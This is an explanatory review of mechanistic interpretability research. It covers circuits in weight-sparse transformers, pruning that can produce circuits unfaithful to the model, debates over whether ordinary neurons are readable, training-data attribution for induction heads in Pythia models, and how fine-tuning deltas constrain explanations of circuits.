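A circuit for closing nested lists gives better evidence that these explanations describe the full model. The model must close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. According to Gao and colleagues, a head in layer 2 averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a head in layer 4 checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If so, the model should fail on long nested lists, because two opening brackets raise the average only a tenth as much in 200 tokens as in 20.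 The unpruned model did fail on them. An unmatched bracket in a code comment also made it close a flat list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the long-list error too.

### Smaller circuits, at a price

At the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

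The researchers measure circuit size mainly by counting edges, which favours sparse models. If ten nodes could each feed ten others, a dense circuit has 100 edges between them, while a sparse circuit with the same nodes may have only a few. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found this effect in pruned vision transformers, whose circuits contained far fewer weights than those of the dense model but just as many nodes. However, Zhang pruned the models after training, which may simplify a computation less than training with the constraint from the start.

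The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers and can't skip much work when the zeros are scattered. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to match frontier models.

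### Carrying a circuit over to a dense model

They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model and a set of "bridges" alongside a fixed dense model. The bridges translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and MLP. The training loss penalizes translation errors, and also any difference from the dense model's output when a forward pass starts in one model and finishes in the other.

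To test the bridges, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

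Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The bridges are learned maps, so they have the same problem as the alignment maps in the previous section.

Other studies have found only partial agreement between sparse and dense models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a dense model's attention sparse. In GPT-2, the attention patterns of the sparse and dense versions matched more often than chance, but only to a limited extent. The paper concludes that the training partly reorganises the computation, so a fact about the sparse version is only a soft reason to prefer an explanation of the dense one.

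How much agreement researchers find also depends on how they measure it. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of a logical proof and compared a dense model with one with 75% of its weights at zero. The ten highest-ranked heads overlapped strongly, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

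### When pruning makes its own circuit

A replication posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026 confirmed that sparse models tend to have smaller circuits, but found that the circuits can misrepresent the model. The replication used sparse and dense models trained on simple English stories, and counted nodes instead of edges. Every sparse model had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of the three tasks, but only two sparse models did on the third. The advantage is therefore not just a result of counting edges.

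The author then pruned for a nonsense task that no model would have learned. In the real task, the model completes "when Rita went home," with "she" and the same sentence about Leo with "he". In the nonsense version, the correct completions were "when" for female names and "is" for male names. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these words with over 95% accuracy, while the real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still few for a behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

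Circuits for real tasks had problems too. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of the nodes that produce this attention pattern, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the value nodes it kept respond almost only to names. Some nodes also changed role. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit. Another detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model.

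The most direct test used a simplified version of indirect object identification. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. This shortcut fails when both names are the same gender.

Of 100 pruning runs from different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender, as the shortcut would. The full model was right 81% of the time on those prompts and 89% on the others, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut alone. The pruning prompts couldn't distinguish the two algorithms, and favoring small circuits often led to the wrong one.

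### Why true zeros don't guarantee a true circuit

Connections whose weights are zero after training are absent from the model itself. Pruning also removes connections that the model does have, by freezing nodes that would normally vary. The result is a different model, which can behave in ways the original does not.

For example, suppose two nodes respond to female names, and one raises the logit for "when" by as much as the other lowers it. In the full model they cancel, so a female name doesn't make "when" more likely. If pruning removes the node that lowers the logit, the remaining node makes "when" more likely after every female name. With thousands of nodes to choose from, gradient descent can find many such combinations.

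Normalisation makes this easier. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation step scales up whatever remains, and a few small contributions can decide the answer. In the replication, fixing the normalisation scales at their values in the full model led to much larger circuits. These circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. The replication's author thinks it is right to fix the scales but doesn't think this solves the whole problem.

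A commenter on the replication suggested ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets chosen by an adversary to do the most damage. A circuit that works only because certain removed nodes no longer cancel others would fail when some of the removed nodes are restored. The adversary needs limits, because it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. In the commenter's work, the adversary must choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs.

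Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires being able to replace an irrelevant node with any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average. They found this standard much harder to meet in early tests.

The replication doesn't show that the string-closing circuit is wrong. It used different models, and Gao and colleagues also checked their descriptions of the string and bracket circuits by hand. The replication also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which led to smaller circuits. Its author thinks using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, although the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes. He or she blames the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. A better test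 would compare sparse and dense models again, using a pruning method that produces faithful circuits.

### Judging one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study when a single weight matters across text that approximates the model's whole training data, rather than pruning for a task. They set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the predictions change most. They then give those tokens to a language model, which writes up to 100 short programs to describe them.

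To score a description, they remove the weight everywhere except at the tokens the description picks out and measure how much of the lost performance returns. They then repeat the test, keeping the weight only at the other tokens. A good description recovers most of the loss in the first test and little in the second. For one weight in a model from Gao and colleagues, the description was "the current token is *import* or *from*". Keeping the weight only at those tokens recovered all of the loss, and keeping it only at the other tokens recovered none.

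The study counts a weight as interpretable if both tests succeed by a wide margin and the description covers no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version requires the result to hold reliably over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | Nonzero weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
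| Sparse, from the replication | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from the replication | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The dense models lose nearly all their apparent successes on new text. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions shifted some rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the models, so the order is more certain than the percentages.

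One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The descriptions link different weights to one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, a distinction missing from the label "detects numbers".

Removing one weight changes the model far less than removing almost all of its nodes, so the problem with pruning affects these results less. But they also explain less, because a description specifies when a weight matters, not what it computes. The programs mostly look at one to three neighbouring tokens, so they can't express a condition such as "inside an open string". The rates are therefore probably too low, since some weights may have a simple role that the programs can't describe.

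### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

In his October 2026 essay for Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the neurons of ordinary networks are readable. If so, researchers don't need to accept the drawbacks of sparse training. He blames InceptionV1's tangled late layers on design flaws, and he found improved versions broadly readable over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars rather than particular kinds of car, but didn't combine unrelated concepts.

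For language models, Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation.) Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In his view, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts developed in small steps from one concept to the next. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what counts as a single job.

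A companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, though telling them from closely related text would be harder. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

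Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer partial support from the Anthropic Fellows Program. They looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the token "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were still spread over many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

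Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that compression is more likely in the residual stream, where the need for it is greater. If so, readable neurons wouldn't make the connections between them equally readable. The single-weight results are compatible with this, because a dense neuron can have one clear function even if none of its thousands of weights does.

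Other researchers are more critical. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the October essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The same article reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

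The most detailed challenge is about how many neurons are involved. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the LessWrong user inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The 92.2% figure also leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the Goodfire model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, or 12% if all of them are ranked together. These shares are still small, but a complete account of one prediction could involve very many readable parts. A circuit for one narrow behaviour might need far fewer, since the measurement covers everything the model predicts.

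Another LessWrong user, testingthewaters (2026), objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used. The user asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safety training. A neuron's description could be accurate on ordinary text but fail on these, just as many of the pruned circuits failed when both names had the same gender.

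## Pythia models: using the training data to explain circuits

Two studies from 2026 tested whether the Pythia models' training data could be used to infer their mechanisms and so exclude some explanations. They tested two arguments, and neither held in its simple form. The first is that a model presumably has no circuit for a kind of text it was never trained on. The second is that a model may process two groups of words differently if one appeared far more often in its training data. Researchers can test these arguments only on models whose training data is public, as Pythia's is.

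### What the training record contains

The research group EleutherAI built Pythia for studies of this kind. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The group trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. For each version, it used the same text in the same order for every model size. Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and training lasts 143,000 steps. The release includes 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each model and a tool that reproduces the exact batch for any step.

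This record lets researchers rule out any text that first appears after a circuit has formed. For example, a text that first appears at step 5,000 can't have helped to build a circuit that was already present at step 4,000. Researchers can also use the record to repeat part of the training with altered data. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most of the pronouns made feminine, and the resulting models had less gender bias on a targeted benchmark.

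The Pile has about 334 billion tokens, but the standard Pythia models were trained on only about 300 billion, so a text can be in the Pile without having been used to train any of them. The record of the training data may also contain mistakes. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) excludes the 2.8-billion-parameter model from its results because of a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the data order.

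### Scoring training examples for a single head

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) looks for the training examples that helped form a particular attention head. Its score adapts the influence function, which estimates how a trained model would change if one example were given slightly more weight.

Let R(θ) be the average training loss of a model with weights θ, and L(z, θ) its loss on one example z. Suppose training has reached a minimum, where the gradient of R is zero. If z gets a small extra weight ε, the minimum moves to a point where

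∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

For a small change Δθ in the weights, the gradient of R goes from zero to about HΔθ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change gives

Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

Any quantity f that depends smoothly on the weights then changes by about ∇fᵀΔθ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

influence(z, f) = −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

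Usually f is the loss on a test example. Chen and colleagues replace it with a measure of what the head does. For an induction head, they run the model on random tokens that repeat and measure how much the head's output directly raises the logits of the tokens it should copy. They also restrict the gradients and the Hessian to the head's own weights, marked here with h:

score(z) = −∇ₕfᵀHₕ⁻¹∇ₕL(z)

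Suppose a head has a single parameter, the curvature is 4, the gradient of the example's loss is −2 and the gradient of f is 3. The score is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, so giving the example an extra weight of 0.01 should raise f by about 0.015. The score is positive because increasing the parameter both lowers the example's loss and raises f.

The Hessian of a real head is too large to invert directly. The query matrix of one head in Pythia-160M has 49,152 weights, so its Hessian has about 2.4 billion entries. Chen and colleagues use an approximation that splits the head's weights into three blocks (query and key together, value, and output) and adds up the blocks' scores.

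The score depends on two doubtful simplifications. Its derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, but Chen and colleagues apply it while the head is still forming. The score also leaves out indirect effects, such as an example strengthening a previous-token head that the induction head relies on. They acknowledge this second limitation. They treat a high score as a prediction rather than proof of causation, and they tested their predictions by retraining the models.

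*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar substitution, replacing the test example with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept.

### Removing and repeating the top examples

Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, two of them smaller than any in the original release. In each model they chose a strong induction head and scored every training sequence from the period in which the head formed. For the 14M model, that period was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which contain 1,024,000 sequences.

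They then retrained each model with the same settings, data order and random seed, changing only how it used the highest-scoring sequences. In one version, they blocked the gradients from these sequences, so the model learned nothing from them. In another, they inserted extra copies. They removed just under 10% of the sequences in each period and repeated a similar share (about 12% in the 160M model). For comparison, they also removed or repeated random sequences.

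Removing the top sequences delayed or weakened the induction head in all four models, and repeating them made it form sooner. Removing or repeating random sequences had little effect. The experiments with previous-token heads gave the same pattern. Chen and colleagues also ablated the induction head in the retrained versions of the 14M model and measured the damage to copying. This ranked the versions in the same order as their attention patterns did.

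Many of the top sequences were highly repetitive, such as XML files with long encoded strings, LaTeX, database rows, and meaningless text like "Aczg" over and over. This is expected, because an induction head is useful on any text that repeats. But repetition doesn't fully explain the ranking. Chen and colleagues also inserted sequences that matched the top ones in their repeated two- and three-token strings, and these had a smaller effect.

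They then had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 sequences for the 14M model and write programs to generate new text from them. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the period by 10 to 16%, depending on the model. In the 160M model, patterns from the 14M model raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while the 160M model's own patterns raised it only to 0.521. The text therefore seems to help because of its structure rather than anything specific to one model.

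### The data set the pace

The models trained without the top sequences eventually reached about the same induction scores as the models trained on those sequences more often. The circuit therefore developed without the removed sequences, although *Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes them as necessary for its development. The paper's lay summary on the conference website is more accurate, since it says that the interventions controlled the "emergence rate".

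The distribution of the scores helps explain this. The top 10% of sequences account for at most half of the total positive influence. They are also spread evenly over the period, although the head forms quite suddenly. In the 14M model, Chen and colleagues replaced the top sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with top sequences from earlier or later steps, and these also worked better than random ones. They conclude that the model steadily accumulates what it needs to form the head, which appears once the model has trained on enough text.

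In a more extreme test, they blocked the gradients from 95% of the sequences, and the head's score still rose. But they chose these sequences at random, so the model still learned from about 5% of the repetitive ones. Each step had 1,024 sequences, so about 51 of them, or roughly 105,000 tokens, were left to learn from. The test shows that an induction head can begin to form with far less text, but not that it can form without repetition.

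A researcher therefore can't rule out an induction head on the grounds that a model saw little XML or LaTeX. The data is also a poor predictor of which head will become an induction head. In the 14M model, the sequences that scored highest for one induction head also scored high for the other induction heads, about ten times as high as for most of the remaining heads. In the 160M model, changing the data lowered one head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. No head's score in the 14M model changed by more than about 0.1.

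In-context learning changed along with the induction heads. It got worse when Chen and colleagues removed the top sequences and better when they repeated them, which they take as causal evidence that induction heads support it. This adds to the evidence from ablating heads in a finished model, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out can't show that forming the circuit caused the ability to develop. But retraining changes the data as well as the heads, and repetitive text may teach a model other ways to use its context. Chen and colleagues accept that such confounders are possible.

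### When the data does prevent induction heads

Some training data seems to prevent induction heads from forming. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small two-layer models on one billion tokens of web text and varied how many tokens the model could see at once. No induction heads formed with a context of 16 tokens or fewer. A context of two tokens would make them impossible, because the pattern "A B A" needs three. The limit of 16 was observed in the experiments, and a likely reason is that short contexts contain few repeated pairs.

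To measure how much repetition a model needs, Aoyama and colleagues generated text with two adjustable properties. Frequency is the share of positions at which an earlier token appears again. Reliability is how often the same token follows it as before. They trained 60 models on different combinations of the two.

Induction heads never formed at a reliability of 10%, however high the frequency, but at a frequency of 10% they formed once reliability reached 30%. The number of repeated pairs in a dataset therefore isn't enough to predict whether induction heads will form. Text with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30% contains as many repeated pairs as text with a frequency of 30% and a reliability of 10%, but only the first produced induction heads.

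The boundary might be elsewhere for larger models or longer training, and it also depends on the measure used to identify induction heads. When each token was independent of the one before it, the usual attention measure detected no induction heads, even in highly repetitive text, but other measures detected partial induction-like behaviour in some of these models.

The training settings also affect when induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues predicted this timing from the batch size and context length alone, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed times. Model size had no significant effect on the timing between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

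*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a more targeted way to test whether a circuit needs a particular learning signal than masking sequences at random. The method excludes the loss on every token that completes a pair already seen in the same text. This masks only 31.7% of the tokens but removes the direct reward for copying wherever such a pair recurs, whereas masking 95% of sequences at random leaves that reward in the remaining 5%. If a circuit still formed under the targeted method, the argument that it needs the reward for copying would fail.

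### Rare words, common words and 75 circuits

Even when a circuit exists, the training data might determine which inputs it handles. Common words appear in that data much more often than rare ones, so a model could have learned separate mechanisms for them. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Because the models' training data, the Pile, is public, they could count how often each token occurs in it.

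The researchers grouped whole words into four frequency bands of 703 words each, matched for length. In the main task, the model reads five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. All the words in a prompt come from one band and appear in random order, so their meaning doesn't help. Each band is one condition, and a fifth condition mixes the bands in proportion to how often the words occur. The researchers ran ACDC, the algorithm that deletes one edge at a time, on three sets of prompts for each condition and model, which gave 75 circuits.

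At first the circuits looked specialised by word frequency. In the four larger models, rare words had larger circuits than common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the rarest frequency band kept 3.2% of the edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common band. Circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, while circuits for more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared more edges on average than two circuits from different bands.

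This last difference was much smaller than the variation between searches. In Pythia-1.4B, the Jaccard index was 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands, so even when two searches were within the same band, most of the edges they found appeared in only one of the two circuits.

To test what the differing edges do, the researchers started with a strict core, the edges found in all five conditions, and added the edges found for only one band. If these edges were part of a mechanism specific to that band, they should have helped mainly with words from it. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points in the other conditions. The same number of random edges raised it by one point. Across the five models, the gain in the other conditions was 81 to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

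The edges found for only one band were also unstable, since around 90% of them appeared in just one of the three searches. Without the core, these edges gave an accuracy of zero.

A looser core, containing every edge found in at least three of the five conditions, did nearly as well as the full circuits. In the four models above 70M, it closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The researchers also copied activations at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In these four models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

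Bayat Makou and colleagues call the pattern phantom specialisation. They argue that it arises because the model has several interchangeable routes for the same computation, and a small change in the input can change which ones ACDC keeps.

The added edges still had a small advantage, helping their own band by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the other conditions. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the removed values with zeros instead of values from a corrupted prompt. This suggests that the replacement method caused the advantage, but using zeros also reduced accuracy in the three largest models to near chance, leaving little to compare. When the researchers replaced the removed values with their averages, the circuits worked better than with zeros, and the advantage was not statistically significant.

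Word frequency did affect how late in the network the models settled on an answer. Provisional predictions read out after each layer showed that the models settled on rare words 78 to 90% of the way through, and on common words 61 to 72% of the way through. The researchers don't know why. A single mechanism could produce this difference, so it isn't evidence that the models handle rare and common words with separate mechanisms.

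A smaller experiment on choosing between "is" and "are" gave similar results. The circuits differed, but for the three bands matched for word length, the added edges helped other bands 94 to 99% as much as their own. Rare words didn't consistently have larger circuits in this task, so that pattern may be specific to copying.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

These results depend on testing exactly the edges that the search selected. Suppose a head sends its output to ten later components, and ACDC keeps two of those edges. Edge-level evaluation passes the head's original output along those two and a corrupted version along the other eight. Source-level evaluation passes the original output along all ten, including the eight that ACDC deleted, because the head has at least one edge in the circuit.

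Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the strict core's accuracy across the five models ranged from 12 to 62% at the edge level and from 51 to 99% at the source level. The gap between the two levels grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest.

A researcher who used source-level evaluation on Pythia-1.4B would think the strict core was almost a complete circuit and might exclude every other edge as unnecessary. But with only its own edges, the core gets about one prompt in eight right. Source-level evaluation can still support a claim about which components matter, but it can't show that a set of edges is enough to perform the task.

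### Could the tests have found two mechanisms?

Finding no difference means little if the tests couldn't have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task that requires two mechanisms. A cue at the start of each prompt determines whether the model should copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the last token, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorised during training.

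Seven of the ten small transformers trained for the study learned both rules. Before the search for circuits, ablation was used to check that the rules relied on different parts of the network. In six models, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not memory, and removing the MLPs in those layers did the opposite.

| Comparison in the six models | Same rule | Different rules |
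|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap (Jaccard index) | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Circuit accuracy | 99.9% | 57.7% |

The accuracy test was a choice between the two rules' answers, so 57.7% is not far above the 50% expected by chance. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure thus found a clear functional difference between the rules, though it had found none between frequency bands.

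The control makes the frequency result more convincing, but it was an easy case. One rule relied on attention heads and the other on MLPs, in models with only four layers. The researchers acknowledge that the control doesn't show whether their method would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained model.

The researchers also describe several limitations. Their circuits don't distinguish token positions or features inside a component, so the transfer test could miss differences at either level. A separate check found slight differences between bands in the positions where the shared edges mattered. The transfer test could also have missed advantages below about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The rarest band had only 97 usable words, so the researchers analysed it separately without matching word length.

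Pretrained models have more than one way to copy text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or other units of meaning. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. The frequency study used random words that are each a single token, so the meaning-based route probably contributed little. Its result therefore applies to word frequency in literal copying and doesn't show that all copying uses one mechanism.

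### Which inferences from the data are sound

The order of the training data is the safest basis for ruling out a cause, provided that the record is correct. A particular text can't have caused a circuit that formed before the model trained on it. The order rarely rules out a whole kind of text, because repetitive sequences appear throughout the Pile. A model that hasn't yet trained on one XML file has already trained on many texts with a similar structure.

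Ruling out a circuit because something was missing from the training data requires a measured threshold below which the circuit doesn't form. The absence of LaTeX is a weak reason to exclude an induction head, because other text can teach the same skill. A much better reason is that repeated pairs in the data were too unreliable for induction heads to form in comparable models. This is still an inference from other models, so it is safer as a soft preference than as a hard constraint.

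Knowing which data helped build a head also doesn't show that the head belongs to the finished circuit. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed induction heads through the training of Pythia-1B and two other models. In Pythia-1B, two heads led when the ability first appeared, and one of them later lost almost all of its induction pattern. A researcher who only traced that head to its training examples would have explained a part that the final model barely uses for induction. To connect the data to the final circuit, the researcher would also have to follow the circuit through later checkpoints.

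A difference in word frequency justifies looking for separate mechanisms, but not assuming that they exist. Before claiming that a model has two mechanisms, a researcher should test each circuit on words from the other frequency group, using only the edges that the search selected. Repeating the search on the same group is just as important, because it shows how much two circuits differ even when both come from the same group of words.

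## Fine-tuned models: using the weight change to narrow the search

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, for example to make it follow instructions. Subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from those after it gives the exact change, called the fine-tuning delta. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the changes may be easier to explain than the whole model. Researchers call this approach model diffing. The delta can rule out some explanations with certainty, but researchers often infer more from it than it supports.

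### What a low-rank update can read and write

A common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B. The new matrix is

W′ = W + BA

For an input x, the layer now computes Wx + B(Ax), so fine-tuning has added only the second term. A has r rows, where r is the rank, so Ax is a vector of r numbers. B(Ax) is the sum of B's r columns, weighted by those numbers.

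Suppose r is 1, A is the row (1, −1, 0) and B is the column (1, 0, 2).

| Input x | Ax | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 5) | 2 | (2, 0, 4) |
| (3, 1, −7) | 2 | (2, 0, 4) |
| (4, 4, 5) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 3, 5) | −2 | (−2, 0, −4) |

The update depends only on the difference between the first two entries of the input, and it always adds a multiple of (1, 0, 2) to the output. An explanation in which the update uses the third input entry or changes the second output entry is wrong.

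The same reasoning rules out much more in a real model. A rank-8 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has no effect on inputs in a subspace of at least 4,088 dimensions. This is guaranteed if the model was fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA.

Many pairs of A and B have the same product, as with a head's query and key matrices, so the individual rows of A have no fixed meaning. Only the full set of directions that A reads and the full set that B writes are properties of the model.

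It also matters which matrix changed. If fine-tuning changed only a head's query matrix, the head may attend to different positions, but it still applies the same transformation to the vectors at those positions.

### Unchanged weights can take on a new role

A frozen component computes the same function as before, but its inputs may have changed. Suppose the layer in the example originally passed its input on unchanged. A frozen neuron in a later layer reads the third entry, subtracts 6 and replaces negative results with zero. Before fine-tuning, the input (3, 1, 5) gave the neuron an output of 0. After fine-tuning, the layer turns the same input into (5, 1, 9), and the neuron outputs 3.

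In terms of the original input, the neuron now responds to x₃ + 2(x₁ − x₂) instead of x₃, even though none of its own weights changed. A researcher therefore can't exclude a component from the explanation of a new behaviour just because fine-tuning didn't change its weights.

It is safer to exclude components that come before the first changed matrix. On the same text, their activations are identical in both models, so they can't be where the models first diverge. This rules out little if fine-tuning changed every layer, and it doesn't apply once the models generate their own text, because their inputs may then differ.

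### Does fine-tuning strengthen an existing circuit?

Researchers often infer that fine-tuning strengthens a circuit the model already had. If so, they could find the circuit in the base model and then search only that circuit in the fine-tuned model. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested this inference in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), using a task in which the model reads what is in each of seven boxes and must then name the contents of one.

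"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, leaving all the MLPs active. It then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
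| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size got at most 1% right, so the original circuit survived fine-tuning. But the faithfulness scores overstate how complete it is, because they include what the base model could already do. Arithmetic training raised Goat-7B's accuracy by 16 percentage points, and the original heads account for only 7 of them.

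When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones, such as passing on the position of the right object or fetching the object itself, which supports the view that the mechanism stayed the same. But a researcher who had searched only the original circuit would have missed more than half of the 175 heads.

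One experiment copied head outputs from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B on the same prompt to find where fine-tuning had improved the model. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to give Llama-7B the fine-tuned model's accuracy. However, those outputs already reflect any improvement in earlier components, so the result doesn't show that the fetching heads themselves got better.

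Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, concluded instead that fine-tuning rewired the components into a new circuit. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem, including addition, number sequences and least common multiples. Using LoRA at rank 32 raised its accuracy from 16–40% to 80–99%. They searched for circuits throughout training using edge attribution with integrated gradients, keeping 5% of the edges each time. In the three tasks they highlight, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, relative to the size of the initial circuit.

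Part of the gap between node changes and edge changes comes from how they are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so a head could lose half its edges without changing the node count. Some of the edge changes may also be noise, since this kind of search can return quite different edges when the prompts are resampled.

Noise is unlikely to explain all the edge changes, because using them to set LoRA ranks improved the results. Wang and colleagues gave the five layers with the most changed edges a LoRA rank of 32 and all other layers a rank of 8. The model scored 82.7% on addition and subtraction up to 300, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. On sequences, it scored 92.2%, compared with 81.7% with random layers.

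The choice of task may explain why the two studies disagree. Llama-7B could already track the boxes fairly well, so fine-tuning could improve a mechanism that already worked. Pythia got most of the mathematics problems wrong before fine-tuning. Its initial circuits were mostly faithful, but a faithful circuit for a task the model fails at mainly reproduces the model's mistakes, so fine-tuning is unlikely to preserve it. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

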